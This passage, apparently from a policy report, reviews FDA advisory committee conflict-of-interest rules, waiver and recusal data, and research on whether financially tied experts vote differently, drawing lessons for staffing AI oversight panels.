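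GAO was not convinced that the FDA had looked hard enough for candidates. FDA officials thought word of mouth was the best way to recruit members, but it could reach only a limited number of people. GAO suggested approaching more retired experts, university researchers, statisticians and epidemiologists. Some former members also blamed recruitment problems on the time commitment, the financial paperwork and the bad publicity around some meetings, which would discourage even people with no conflicts. In September 2026 the FDA (2026) announced a nationwide search for voting members and consumer representatives, so recruitment is still a problem 18 years later.

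Congress tightened the rules in the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007, which applied the "essential expertise" test to all of the agency's advisory committees and capped waivers. GAO gives the cap as 95% in fiscal year 2008, falling by five points a year to 75% in 2012. These percentages make sense only as fractions of an earlier waiver rate. Only 16% of participants had needed any kind of permission a few years before, so a cap of 75% of all seats would have had no effect. On that reading, the FDA had to cut its waiver rate by a quarter over five years.

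The agency added its own limits in guidance published in August 2008. A member would generally not take part if their disqualifying interests, including those of a spouse and minor children, exceeded $50,000, however valuable their knowledge. A member within that limit could still receive a waiver. The guidance set out a 10-step procedure for deciding whether a conflict existed and, if so, whether the need for the member outweighed it. An earlier draft would have barred anyone with a financial conflict from voting. The final version let them vote, as Pink Sheet's *Advisory Committee Policy Allows Members With Financial Conflicts To Vote* reported.

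The $50,000 limit was crude because it ignored a member's wealth and how much the meeting could move the share price, but outsiders could check whether the FDA had followed it. In 2010 the agency also proposed to disclose more by naming the company or institution behind each waived interest, according to a Federal Register (2012) notice. It issued final guidance on what it would publish in 2014.

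In the Food and Drug Administration Safety and Innovation Act of 2012, Congress removed the cap and the separate "essential expertise" test, leaving the government-wide tests. It also told the FDA to issue guidance on how it reviews interests that members disclose but that are not disqualifying conflicts. The FDA withdrew its 2008 guidance in 2019, intending to update it to reflect the 2012 Act and later changes in the agency's own policy. In July 2025, FDA officials told GAO that a draft replacement was still under internal review.

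GAO noted in March 2026 that Congress had required the guidance more than 13 years earlier. GAO asked the FDA to set a timetable, publish its current method in the meantime and explain how it screens guest speakers. The Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, agreed, but GAO lists all three recommendations as open, and no replacement guidance seems to have appeared since.

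Outsiders can't check whether the FDA applies its own methods consistently, for either financial waivers or appearance authorizations. The public can read each decision on a financial waiver, but not the method the FDA used to reach it. The FDA described its method for appearance authorizations in a draft, *Procedures for Evaluating Appearance Issues and Granting Authorizations for Participation* (2016), but doesn't publish the individual decisions.

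### How often the FDA recuses members or grants waivers

Recusals and waivers are now uncommon. GAO studied 17 meetings that the two committees dealing with opioids held between June 2018 and May 2025. The FDA issued 496 invitations to members for these meetings, which resulted in 15 recusals, one waiver and seven appearance authorizations. The table compares these meetings with those of other drug committees through fiscal year 2024. The last column is calculated from GAO's counts.

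| Committee | Invitations | Recusals | Waivers | Waivers per 100 invitations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The two opioid committees | 496 | 15 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Cancer drugs | 673 | 57 | 24 | 3.6 |
| Gastrointestinal drugs | 104 | 4 | 6 | 5.8 |
| Pharmacy compounding | 82 | 1 | 5 | 6.1 |
| All 17 committees outside the opioid meetings | 2,566 | 123 | 51 | 2.0 |

The cancer committee received nearly half of the waivers in the last row and also had the most recusals. It met more often than any other committee, but that explains only part of the difference, since it had only about a quarter of the invitations. Ties to drug companies may be more common among cancer specialists. On the pharmacy compounding committee, which advises on medicines that pharmacies mix for individual patients, waivers outnumbered recusals by five to one. Those figures cover only three meetings, so a single unusual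 panel could account for them.

Across these 17 committees, the FDA recused more than twice as many people as it gave waivers to. But these figures cover only the people it invited. If staff already know that someone consults for the company under review, they may never invite that person, and the figures will not include the exclusion. A recusal rate of 3% at the opioid meetings could therefore mean that few experts had conflicts, or that the FDA had become good at not inviting those who did.

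Between fiscal years 2015 and 2024, zero to almost 4% of meeting participants across the agency received waivers each year. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 16% from 2004 and 2006, which includes appearance authorizations, but they suggest that waivers did not rise sharply again after Congress removed the cap. Two studies that GAO reviewed found a decline at the drug committees, and both linked the drop after late 2008 to the 2007 Act. It is less clear why the rate stayed low after 2012. The FDA may have found enough experts without conflicts, or decided that most experts with conflicts weren't worth the criticism a published waiver brought.

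Appearance authorizations get less attention than waivers but are probably more common. The FDA's drug center granted 87 authorizations between fiscal years 2018 and 2024, compared with 51 waivers over a slightly shorter period. The waivers on the FDA's website don't include these authorizations, so they give an incomplete picture of its panels.

### People who need no waiver

Some people take part in FDA meetings without going through this process. For example, the industry representative can join the discussion but not vote. Conflict-of-interest requirements don't apply to the representative, whose role is to speak for companies.

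In April 2025 Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, announced that the agency would remove industry representatives from its committees wherever the law allowed, citing low public trust. The law often doesn't allow this, because committees that advise on the testing and approval of new drugs must include someone from the drug industry whose company is not directly affected by the matter. Industry representatives were still taking part in July 2026, when a vice president of Jazz Pharmaceuticals sat as the non-voting industry member at a meeting on compounding, according to DLA Piper's *Compounding at the crossroads* (2026), an account by two lawyers who attended.

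These representatives don't vote, so removing them can't directly change a panel's votes. It may reduce the industry's influence on the discussion, but the other members already know whose interests the representative serves. A voting member with a less obvious tie is probably a greater risk. Consumer representatives, for example, do vote. *Patient and Consumer Reps on FDA Advisory Committees Frequently Tied to Pharma-Funded* (Millman, 2026) describes a study that found frequent links between patient and consumer representatives and groups with drug-company funding. An AI panel could have the same problem if its civil society member's organization took money from a developer.

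The FDA can hear from a conflicted expert without giving them a vote by inviting them as a guest speaker. Guest speakers fill in a similar disclosure form. If the FDA finds a conflict, it can withdraw the invitation, or it can let them speak without a formal waiver as long as they state their interests at the start of the meeting or of their talk. Of 22 guest speakers at the opioid meetings, 15 made a statement about their finances. Some had taken consulting fees from drug companies. This arrangement would suit an AI committee that needed a developer's engineer to explain a training method but didn't want them to help decide whether the model was safe.

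The FDA has also begun to use "expert panels", roundtable discussions at which invited scientists review evidence and can recommend regulatory action, and held five in 2025. Agency officials told GAO that these panels are not advisory committees and are not covered by the Federal Advisory Committee Act, so GAO left them out of its review. The (b)(3) waiver exists only for committees under that Act, and the FDA's duty to publish waivers before a meeting comes from its advisory committee law. An agency that can get similar advice from either kind of panel can therefore choose how much scrutiny its advisers will face. BioCentury's *Peptides, RP1 advisory committees will test FDA's credibility* (2026) reported that the acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, had since restored the routine use of advisory committees.

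### When an agency chooses members with industry ties

A regular advisory committee doesn't guarantee independence either. In July 2026 the compounding committee considered whether pharmacies should be allowed to make seven peptides, which wellness clinics sell for healing injuries and building muscle. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had publicly supported wider access. Earlier versions of the committee, made up mostly of university experts, had voted against a series of peptides. According to ABC News' *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals* (2026), the new members included a doctor whose clinics sold peptide injections and another who charged $500 for peptide and hormone consultations.

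FDA staff raised concerns internally about these conflicts, as RAPS's *This Week at FDA*, a newsletter on drug regulation, reported the week before the meeting. The agency then added several academics without industry ties. Even so, at least seven of the panel's 20 members had financial ties to the peptide industry, according to PBS News' *FDA advisory panel recommends easing access to 6 out of 7 popular* (2026).

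The panel backed six of the seven peptides against the advice of FDA scientists, several by 8 votes to 6. The academics mostly voted no, Perrone (2026) reported in *RFK Jr.'s peptide push narrowly gains backing from FDA advisers despite objections*. In October the health department told the FDA not to act against pharmacies that sold half a dozen of these substances. Perrone reported in *FDA scientists opposed the Trump administration's move to ease peptides access* (2026) that the department had first wanted a formal regulation declaring them safe for compounding, but changed its approach after FDA officials warned that the agency's scientists would not support one.

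Neither Perrone's report on the vote nor DLA Piper's account of the meeting mentions any waivers. Some members may not have needed a waiver, because a list of permitted ingredients applies to compounding pharmacies in general. The exemption for industry-wide matters could cover a salaried pharmacist whose employer was affected only in the same way as other compounding pharmacies, but it would not cover an employee's shares in the employer.

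Any waiver based on need would have been hard to justify, because the FDA had found qualified people for earlier panels at Duke, Harvard and Johns Hopkins without appointing anyone who sold peptides. Supporters of the new panel could reply that academics who had never prescribed these substances lacked practical experience, but guest speakers, who don't vote, could have provided it.

The conflict rules are based on the assumption that an agency accepts members with conflicts only reluctantly. FDA regulations allow the health secretary or the commissioner to appoint members directly, outside the usual nomination process, and the three legal tests let the agency judge how much it needs an expert. If the officials who choose members want people from the industry, they can also make a waiver seem necessary by not inviting anyone else. An AI oversight body could guard against this by having someone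 with no role in appointments confirm that it had searched for an expert without ties before it granted a waiver.

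## Do experts with financial ties vote differently?

Several of the peptide panel's votes in July 2026 were so close that its members' industry ties could have decided them. But a doctor who sells peptides probably thought well of them before opening a clinic, so a single meeting can't show whether financial ties changed any votes. Researchers have therefore looked for patterns across hundreds of FDA meetings. Some found that members with ties to drug companies vote for drugs a little more often than their colleagues do, and others found no difference. The clearest result concerns exclusive ties, which are financial ties to the company under review but to none of its competitors.

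### Drug panels from 2001 to 2004

*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie and colleagues, 2006) draws on the transcripts of 221 meetings that 16 FDA drug committees held over four years. Peter Lurie was then at Public Citizen, which had threatened in 2001 to sue the FDA for more detailed disclosure. At least one voting member declared a conflict at 73% of the meetings. Members had a conflict in 51% of their appearances on the anesthetics committee but in only 10% on the reproductive health committee.

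The transcripts recorded only 22 recusals, about 1% of appearances by standing members, and gave reasons for four of them. In one of those cases, the member had invented a competing product. He then gave a presentation as a member of the public at the same meeting.

Lurie and colleagues analyzed votes from the 76 meetings that included a yes-or-no vote on a particular drug. They picked one question from each meeting, preferring questions about whether the FDA should approve the drug, and hid the members' conflicts from the person who entered the votes.

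Removing the conflicted members' votes never changed a result, although only 43 of the 76 meetings had a conflicted voter to remove. The margin became less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at eight. Much of this shift may reflect arithmetic rather than bias. For example, removing three conflicted members from a 12–0 vote for a drug reduces the margin from 12 to nine, even though they voted the same way as everyone else. Up to half of the votes in this analysis were unanimously in favour.

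A better test compares members with and without ties at the same meeting, so they are all judging the same drug. Unanimous votes can't reveal a difference, so the researchers dropped them. In the table, a relative risk above 1 means members with ties were more likely to vote for the drug.

| Member's tie | Meetings compared | Relative risk | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To the company under review | 11 | 0.74 | 0.39–1.39 |
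| To a competitor | 18 | 1.20 | 1.12–1.28 |
| To either | 23 | 1.10 | 1.03–1.17 |

A relative risk of 1.10 means that if 60% of members without ties vote for a drug, about 66% of those with ties will. The paper also interprets the figure to mean that each conflicted person raises the chance that the whole meeting favours the drug by 10%. That is a much bigger claim, and it doesn't follow from the analysis.

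The researchers checked these results with a simulation. For each meeting, they used the share of untied members who voted for the drug as the chance that a tied member would vote for it. Over 100,000 runs, members with ties to competitors should have cast about 29.5 favourable votes. They actually cast 36, more than chance could easily explain. The simulation showed no significant difference for ties to the company under review or for all ties combined. Panels with a larger share of conflicted members weren't more likely to favour the drug either.

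Lurie, who later moved to the Center for Science in the Public Interest (2024), described the relationship he had found as "small" in testimony to the FDA. The study's main weakness is that it had only 11 meetings for testing the tie that worries people most, a tie to the company under review. The confidence interval for members with that tie ranges from 61% less likely to vote for the drug to 39% more likely.

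Conflicted members can still decide a vote. In 2005, just after the study period, a panel considered the safety of three painkillers known as COX-2 inhibitors. Members who had taken consulting fees from the drugs' makers cast 93% of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56% for members without conflicts. Without the conflicted members, the panel would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market. The study would have excluded this meeting even if the dates had matched, because the FDA classified it as a discussion of a general issue.

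### When does a vote serve the voter's interest?

Members with ties to a competitor were more likely to vote for the drug (relative risk 1.20), which is the strangest result in the table. Someone who owns a competitor's shares usually has a reason to vote against the drug, as with the January 2025 waiver. Lurie and colleagues counted any vote for the drug as favourable to industry, whichever company the member had ties to. The FDA counted a vote against the drug as serving the interests of a member with ties to a competitor. By the FDA's measure, these members leaned against their own financial interests.

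The FDA's measure tests whether members vote to make money, while Lurie's is better at detecting a general sympathy with drug companies. His paper suggests that having any tie may be a sign of such sympathy. Someone who regularly consults for the industry may think well of new drugs in general, including those of her client's rivals.

It can also be hard to say which vote would help a member's company. The makers of the COX-2 inhibitors were competitors, but a finding that one of the drugs was dangerous could have frightened patients away from all three. Outsiders usually couldn't work out how closely two companies competed, because FDA disclosure rules introduced in January 2002 did not require the competitor's name. At meetings on specific products, the share of competitor ties disclosed with a name fell from 54% before the change to 1% afterwards.

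The FDA then paid Eastern Research Group (ERG), a consulting firm, for a larger study, which appeared in 2009. Lurie's team supplied its original data and answered questions about its methods. ERG expanded the analysis from one FDA center to three and moved its end date from the end of 2004 to early 2008. It found no statistically significant relationship between financial ties and votes, according to the Milbank Memorial Fund's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2016).

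That result is evidence against a large, uniform bias, but a study can also find no effect because it combines ties that push in opposite directions. Suppose members without ties vote for a drug 60% of the time, those with ties to its maker 70% of the time, and those with ties to a competitor 50% of the time. If the last two groups are the same size, their combined rate is 60%, and their ties seem to make no difference. Studying more meetings wouldn't fix this. The choice of measure can even reverse the result. In *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (Cooper and Golec, 2019), conflicts were associated with slightly more votes for approval under a narrow measure and fewer under a broad one.

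### Exclusive ties

Pham-Kanter (2014) distinguished members with ties only to the company under review from members who also had ties to its competitors. Her data covered 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at drug committee meetings from 1997 to 2011. She used a statistical model to estimate how the odds of a favourable vote differed between members with each kind of tie and members with none.

The odds of a yes vote are the chance of a yes vote divided by the chance of a no vote. If a member without ties has a 60% chance of voting yes, her odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. Pham-Kanter found an odds ratio of 1.49 for exclusive ties, so a member with such ties would have odds of about 2.2, or a 69% chance of voting yes. The table gives the same calculation for three starting probabilities, because the size of the increase depends on how likely members without ties are to vote yes.

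| Member's tie | Odds ratio | p-value | If an untied member's chance is 30% | If it is 60% | If it is 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To the company and its competitors | 1.16 | 0.48 | 33% | 64% | 91% |
| To the company alone | 1.49 | 0.03 | 39% | 69% | 93% |
| On the company's advisory board alone | 4.97 | 0.005 | 68% | 88% | 98% |

The 60% is an illustration. Members actually voted for the company 52% of the time overall, according to The New York Times' *Doctors’ Magical Thinking About Conflicts of Interest* (2014). The figure was 63% for members with exclusive ties and 84% for those who served on the company's advisory board and on no competitor's.

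Members who owned shares only in the company, or gave paid talks only for it, also tended to vote more favourably. Members who had received honoraria from both the company and its competitors were less likely to vote for the company than members with no ties. At a conference covered in AJMC's *ISPOR Panelists Ask, Can the FDA Advisory Committee Process Be Strengthened?*, Pham-Kanter (who now publishes as Genevieve Kanter) concluded from this that conflicts can matter a great deal but that a financial tie is not in itself a cause for outrage, and "we have to look at the nature of the tie".

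Exclusive ties to one company might plausibly be worse than ties to several. Someone who owns shares in two rivals may lose on one what she gains on the other. A consultant with five clients can risk annoying one of them. Companies may also compete to hire the most respected experts, who have a reputation to protect and may be harder to impress.

However, the study's evidence for a difference between exclusive ties and ties to both sides is weaker than its summary suggests. The result for exclusive ties was statistically significant and the result for ties to both sides was not, but that doesn't mean the two differ significantly from each other. The published p-values imply 95% confidence intervals of roughly 1.04 to 2.14 for exclusive ties and 0.77 to 1.75 for ties to both sides. These ranges overlap so much that a gap as large as the one between 1.49 and 1.16 would often arise by chance.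 The data fit either a real difference or a similar, modest lean in both groups.

The evidence for the advisory board result is stronger. The implied interval for its odds ratio runs from about 1.6 to 15, and even an odds ratio of 1.6 would raise a 60% chance of a yes vote to 71%. But Pham-Kanter examined several kinds of tie, and each added comparison makes a false positive more likely. If she made a dozen, the chance that at least one would reach a p-value of 0.005 by accident is about 6%. A reader could reasonably believe that experts with this kind of tie are markedly more likely to vote yes and still doubt that the odds ratio is as high as five.

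Even a real bias would rarely change a panel's decision if only one member had it. A typical meeting in the 2001–2004 data had 13 voting members, nine standing and four temporary. Suppose 12 of them have no ties and each independently has a 60% chance of voting yes. They would split 6–6 about 18% of the time, and the 13th vote would decide the result only in those cases. An exclusive tie that raises the 13th member's chance of voting yes from 60% to 69% would therefore change the panel's decision about 1.6% of the time. Membership on the company's advisory board would change it about 5% of the time.

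At the lower rate, fewer than one of 43 meetings would end differently. So the bias Pham-Kanter found is compatible with Lurie and colleagues' finding that removing the conflicted voters changed no result. Bias is much more likely to change a result when several members share a tie, as on the COX-2 panel, where ten voters had ties to the industry.

### The 2026 review and the public speakers

*Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* (2026) is a systematic review of 18 studies published between 2006 and 2022. The evidence on members' votes was mixed, and some studies found no significant association with financial ties. The review included only peer-reviewed work in medical databases, so ERG's report to the FDA would not have qualified. Including it would presumably have made the evidence even more mixed.

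The review found a much more consistent pattern among public speakers, the patients, doctors and campaigners who address a panel but don't vote. Those with financial conflicts were more likely to support the product, with odds ratios between 3.0 and 6.1. These ratios look very large partly because most speakers support approval anyway. If 80% of speakers without conflicts are in favour, an odds ratio of 3.0 means that 92% of speakers with conflicts are too, and a ratio of 6.1 means that 96% are.

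At 161 FDA drug advisory meetings from 2015 to 2023, 82% of the 1,481 public testimonies supported approval, according to Mass General Brigham's *Positive Experiences, Conflicts of Interest Dominate FDA Drug Advisory Meetings*. HealthDay's *Most Speakers at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings Support Drug Approval* reported that 43% of the speakers disclosed a conflict of interest and that those speakers were 11% more likely to recommend approval.

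The difference between speakers and members may come from how they are chosen, and doesn't show that money changes speakers' minds more easily. The FDA chooses and screens members, but a company can choose which of its supporters to bring. Lurie and colleagues counted 47 occasions on which a company flew a speaker to a meeting about its own product. They also found that 89% of public speakers' conflicts were with the company under review, compared with 22% of standing members' conflicts.

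A drug company may pay travel expenses for patients who already support its drug. In *Financial conflicts of interest during meetings of the cardiovascular and renal* (2022), a study of one drug committee, travel expenses were the most common conflict among speakers. Speakers who had the disease being discussed were also far more likely to testify in favour, with an odds ratio of 13, although the confidence interval was wide (3 to 60). A study that ignored who was ill could easily attribute a patient's support to paid travel when it came from hope for a treatment.

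### What voting records leave out

Only members who pass the screening vote. A study of votes at the opioid meetings that GAO examined would include the one member with a waiver but not the 15 recused members, who probably had more serious conflicts. In the early 2000s, the FDA automatically excluded anyone with more than $100,000 invested in an affected company, or with more than 15% of their net worth in such investments, so the early studies can't show how someone with a million dollars at stake would vote.

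A finding that screened members vote normally may mean that conflicts are harmless, or that the screening works. Knowing which is true matters much more to anyone who wants to relax the rules than it does to the FDA if it only wants to know whether the people it already admits are biased.

The studies may also count some voters with ties as having none. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) examines links that the usual disclosures miss. At 38% of voting meetings between 2013 and 2022, a patient or consumer representative was active in an advocacy group that took money from drug companies. At 11%, the group had taken money from the company under review. The representatives often didn't mention these links at the meeting. If they tend to favor the company, counting them as having no ties raises the comparison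 group's approval rate and hides part of the difference a study is trying to measure.

It is also hard to tell whether a tie causes a belief or follows from it. Companies choose their own advisers and have little reason to pick someone who thinks their drug doesn't work. An expert who sits on only one company's advisory board may have joined because its approach impressed her, and she might have voted for its drug even without a fee. This explanation fits the advisory board result especially well, since a board seat usually involves more mutual choice than a shareholding does.

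Some evidence suggests that financial ties can precede a change in behavior. The New York Times column describes a study of doctors who attended two all-expenses-paid symposia on new drugs. Most of those interviewed said that accepting such invitations would not influence their use of the drugs, but the doctors' prescriptions nearly tripled afterwards, far outpacing the national increase. Comparing the same people before and after isolates the effect of a tie better than comparing two different groups on a panel. But the symposia also provided information, which could itself have changed what doctors prescribed. Prescribing is also private, so the result may not apply to panel members who have to defend their votes in public.

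When an agency chooses a panel, it may not matter at first whether a member leans towards voting yes because of money or conviction. Either way, a member with an 88% chance of voting yes is a problem on a panel meant to balance sceptics and optimists. The cause matters when the agency picks a remedy, because selling her shares might remove a financial temptation but wouldn't change her mind about the drug.

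Comparing votes within a meeting can also miss the influence members have on one another through discussion. Suppose a respected specialist with a tie persuades her whole panel, so that everyone's chance of voting yes rises from 60% to 75%. She is then no more likely to vote yes than her colleagues, so the comparison will find no bias. Removing her vote afterwards doesn't undo her influence on the other votes. Lurie and colleagues tried to allow for this by testing whether panels with more conflicted members were more favourable to drugs. They found no relationship, but with 76 meetings on very different drugs, they could easily have missed one. The order in which members vote may also affect how far they follow one another.

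### Separating skill from bias

The most basic difficulty is that nobody knows how the members should have voted. A tied member who votes yes more often than her colleagues may be biased, or she may understand the drug better than they do.

Suppose a committee reviews 100 drugs, and the benefits outweigh the risks for exactly half of them. A member with no ties votes for 70% of the good drugs and 30% of the bad ones. A specialist with ties to the industry votes for 95% of the good drugs and 35% of the bad ones. The specialist votes yes 65% of the time and the other member 50%, which gives an odds ratio of about 1.9, larger than the one Pham-Kanter found for exclusive ties. But the specialist is right about 80 drugs and the other member about only 70, because she recognises many more of the good drugs and votes for only slightly more of the bad ones. A study that counts only yes votes would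 make her look biased because it doesn't measure accuracy.

In *Experts and Financial Ties* (2016), Camara and Kyle set out to estimate skill and bias separately for each committee member. They built a statistical model of how members vote that allowed for ties both to the company under review and to its competitors. They also collected data on members' degrees, age, areas of expertise and scientific work. This is a better approach than asking only who votes yes, because the people with the most ties may also know the most.

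Models of this kind usually assume that each drug is either good or bad and that each member sees an imperfect signal of which it is. Fitting the model means finding the levels of accuracy and leniency that best explain everyone's votes. Because the truth is hidden, these estimates come largely from how the members agree and disagree. If most of a panel shares the same mistaken enthusiasm for a drug, the model may rate those members as accurate and a lone dissenter as unskilled. The results depend on assumptions that the votes alone can't fully test.

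Another way to assess votes is to treat the FDA's final decision as the correct answer. *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds* (Gaffney, 2015) reported on research that compared panels' votes with the agency's decisions and concluded that conflicts had little practical effect. But the FDA usually follows its panels. AJMC reported that researcher Joseph Daval found the agency's decisions agreed with panel votes 86% of the time a year later. If a biased panel persuades the agency to approve a bad drug, this method counts the panel's vote as correct.

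Better measures of whether a panel was right are scarce. Forrest, Lodge and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, found only 15 studies of what besides trial results may influence the FDA's approvals. Ten of them used the speed of approval as a main outcome, rather than the decision itself or its quality. A drug's later safety record would be more informative but still imperfect, since a panel can decide reasonably on the evidence available and turn out to be wrong.

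### What carries over to AI panels

The drug studies support asking an AI expert about ties to every developer, not just the one under review. They also suggest that a continuing advisory role deserves more attention than its pay alone would warrant. Someone who has advised one developer on safety for three years may have a stronger lean than someone who has given a paid talk at each of four companies, even if the total fees are the same. An AI oversight body can take that lean into account when choosing a panel without knowing whether the money or the expert's prior beliefs caused it.

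The distinction between exclusive and non-exclusive ties is harder to apply to frontier AI, because so few developers train frontier models. Delaying a single model could send customers straight to two or three rivals. An expert who owns shares only in one of those rivals could therefore gain from a delay, and Pham-Kanter's result for people with ties to both sides does not apply to that expert. Someone with equal stakes in all the main developers might have little to gain whether or not the model is delayed.

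That same person could be badly conflicted when the panel considers a rule for the whole industry. If a proposed testing requirement would cost every developer money, her shares would all give her a reason to oppose it. The FDA studies provide little evidence about this situation because they mostly examined votes on particular products. Lurie and colleagues left general meetings out of their voting analysis, although members had conflicts in 34% of their appearances at those meetings, compared with 23% at meetings on specific products.

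The sums may also be much larger in AI. In the 2001–2004 data, 30% of the investments whose value members disclosed were worth more than $25,000, and the FDA's limits kept out the largest holdings. A former employee of a frontier developer may own shares worth many times that. The odds ratio of 1.49 from the drug panels is therefore not a reliable estimate of how she would vote. Her bias could well be larger, and none of these studies included enough people like her to measure it.

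An AI body would also need a long time to learn from its own votes whether financial ties affect them. Suppose a 13-member panel votes on ten models a year and always includes one member with an exclusive tie. If that tie raised the member's chance of voting yes from 60% to 69%, the body would need about 22 years of votes to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. It might detect a jump from 60% to 88% within a year or two. Several oversight bodies could shorten the wait by pooling their records, but only if they recorded how each member voted and which ties each member had. A panel that reaches a single opinion by consensus would have no individual votes to analyze.

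## What expertise is lost when conflicted members are excluded?

Excluding a member with financial ties removes her expertise along with any bias. The FDA tried to measure this loss of expertise in 2007. It paid ERG, the consulting firm that later studied panel votes, to find out whether its conflicted advisers were more expert than the others and whether it could replace them.

*Measuring Conflict of Interest and Expertise on FDA Advisory Committees* (Ackerley, Eyraud and Mazzotta, 2007) examined 124 standing members who attended 16 meetings between December 2005 and October 2006. The 32 members with waivers averaged 0.40 on an index of expertise and the rest averaged 0.31, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce (p = 0.003).

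### How the expertise index works

The index is the unweighted average of four scores, one each for total years of experience, years of clinical work, number of publications and H-index. A scientist has an H-index of 20 if 20 of her papers have at least 20 citations each. On each measure, the lowest member in the sample scores 0, the highest scores 1 and everyone else falls proportionally in between. The members had between 0 and 722 publications, so someone with 200 scores 0.28 on that measure.

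| Measure | Average with waivers | Average without waivers | Increase that would raise the index by 0.09 on its own |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Years of experience | 28.3 | 25.0 | 13.7 |
| Years of clinical work | 20.9 | 16.6 | 17.3 |
| Publications | 233 | 149 | 260 |
| H-index | 29.4 | 21.8 | 28.1 |

Members with waivers had a moderate lead over their colleagues on all four measures. The last column makes the gap look enormous, but it doesn't mean they had 260 more publications. The lead remained significant when ERG dropped any one of the measures.

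The index doesn't measure how much a member knows about the topic of a particular meeting, which is what an agency usually wants from an expert. Older members and those with long publication lists also score higher. One member with a waiver, a nurse with 26 years of experience and an H-index of 1, scored 0.22 but may have understood better than anyone else in the room how cancer patients cope with a treatment. ERG added clinical experience to the index partly because women scored significantly lower than men without it. Many of the consumer representatives were women, and consumer representatives tend to publish less.

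The comparison also has a selection problem. The FDA granted 85% of these waivers under the test that weighs the need for a member's services against the conflict. If it applied that test as intended, it would have been more likely to recuse conflicted members with ordinary credentials, leaving them out of the "with waivers" group. Members with waivers would then look more expert than their colleagues even if industry ties and expertise were unrelated among scientists in general. Ackerley and colleagues take the gap as support for the shared pool dilemma, but it is better evidence of what the FDA would have lost by refusing those particular waivers.

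The size of a conflict had no clear relationship with expertise. Across 46 waivers, the median conflict was worth $14,500 and the largest about $103,000. The rank correlation between a conflict's value and the member's score on the index was −0.19, on a scale from −1 to 1, and not statistically distinguishable from zero. The FDA could therefore have refused waivers for the largest conflicts without disproportionately losing its most expert members. The $50,000 limit that the agency adopted the following year would have ruled out about eight of the 46 waivers (17%). The sample includes nobody with a million dollars at stake, so it can't show whether the same holds for very large conflicts.

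### Seventy possible replacements

ERG then looked for possible replacements for the conflicted members. It chose the four meetings with the most waivers, where 17 members had waivers, and searched citation databases and medical schools' websites for people who had published heavily in the same fields. It looked closely at about 212 people and kept 70, at least three for each member. The search took about 88 hours.

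The 70 candidates averaged 0.54 on the index, compared with 0.40 for members with waivers. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because ERG left out the candidates' years of clinical work, which it didn't know, and seems to have scored the candidates on a different scale. Recalculating from its published data, with the same three measures and scale for everyone, gives about 0.50 for the candidates and 0.40 for the 17 members. But ERG found most of the candidates by looking for people with long publication lists and then scored them largely on their publications, so a high average was almost guaranteed.

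FDA staff next searched the candidates' papers for statements about their finances. Of the 70 candidates, 32 had disclosed financial conflicts, five had indirect ones such as company research grants, and 30 had declared none. Staff found no information on the other three.

| Field | Members to replace | Candidates found | Candidates declaring no conflicts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neurology | 5 | 16 | 10 |
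| Oncology or hematology | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| Biostatistics | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| Pharmacology | 2 | 7 | 1 |
| Oncology nursing | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Health literacy | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Clinical pharmacology | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Endocrinology | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Lung disease and asthma | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Urological cancer | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 17 | 70 | 30 |

On these figures the FDA could have filled every seat except one in pharmacology. But when the agency ran the same search on the 17 members it knew had conflicts, it found financial conflicts for only 11. Three of the other six had stated in print that they had no conflicts. These statements may have been honest, because a tie may begin after a paper comes out, and US law counts some interests that journals don't ask about, such as shares owned by a scientist's employer.

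ERG concluded that the FDA's ability to create a conflict-free panel was "speculative", and that trying would cost much more and could delay important decisions. Consumer groups drew the opposite conclusion from the same data. According to the Center for Science in the Public Interest's *Despite Official Spin, Report Shows FDA Can Easily Find Experts Without Conflicts*, one official could have replaced a committee's conflicted advisers in a week, choosing from nearly two independent experts for every open seat. FDAnews' *FDA Can Find Unconflicted Advisory Committee Members, Groups Say* (2007) reported that six groups wrote to the FDA's commissioner to make this case.

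Both sides had a stake in the outcome. The FDA had paid for the study, run the search for conflicts and helped write that part of the report, while the groups were campaigning for stricter rules.

The groups' figure of nearly two experts per seat is too high. If the search missed conflicts among the 70 candidates at the same rate as among the 17 known members, about 49 candidates had a conflict, and about nine of those would have declared that they had none. That leaves about 21 independent candidates for 17 seats, or 1.2 per seat. If half of them declined, the FDA would have had only 10 or 11.

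However, ERG stopped at 70 names. Tripling the 88-hour search would add little more than a month of one person's work, not a great burden for an agency filling four-year terms. Some of the 32 candidates with disclosed conflicts could probably also have served, since a neurologist who consults for one company needs no waiver for a meeting about an unrelated drug. The groups were therefore closer to the truth about whether independent experts existed. ERG had a stronger point about narrow fields, where the FDA might depend on a single candidate who could turn out to have a conflict or decline to serve.

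ERG didn't contact any of the candidates, though calling them was the obvious next step. The Union of Concerned Scientists, one of the groups behind the 2007 letter, nominated more than 60 scientists for FDA advisory committees in June 2012, according to RAPS's *Group Nominates More Than 60 Scientists to Fill Advisory Committee Vacancies* (2012).

The FDA's later record is better evidence than either side had in 2007. Kanter, Mankowitz and Lurie (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Federal Vaccine Advisory Committees*, found that the share of members with waivers at meetings of the FDA's vaccine committee fell from 11.1% in 2000 to below 4% from 2010 onwards, and was zero in 10 of the years studied. This shows that the FDA could run panels without waivers, at least for vaccines.

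The FDA recused an average of 7.4% of the committee's members between late 2012 and mid-2024, or about one person from a typical panel of 15. Kanter and colleagues didn't measure expertise, so their figures don't show whether the panels without waivers had as much expertise as the earlier ones.

### Drug panels after the 2007 Act

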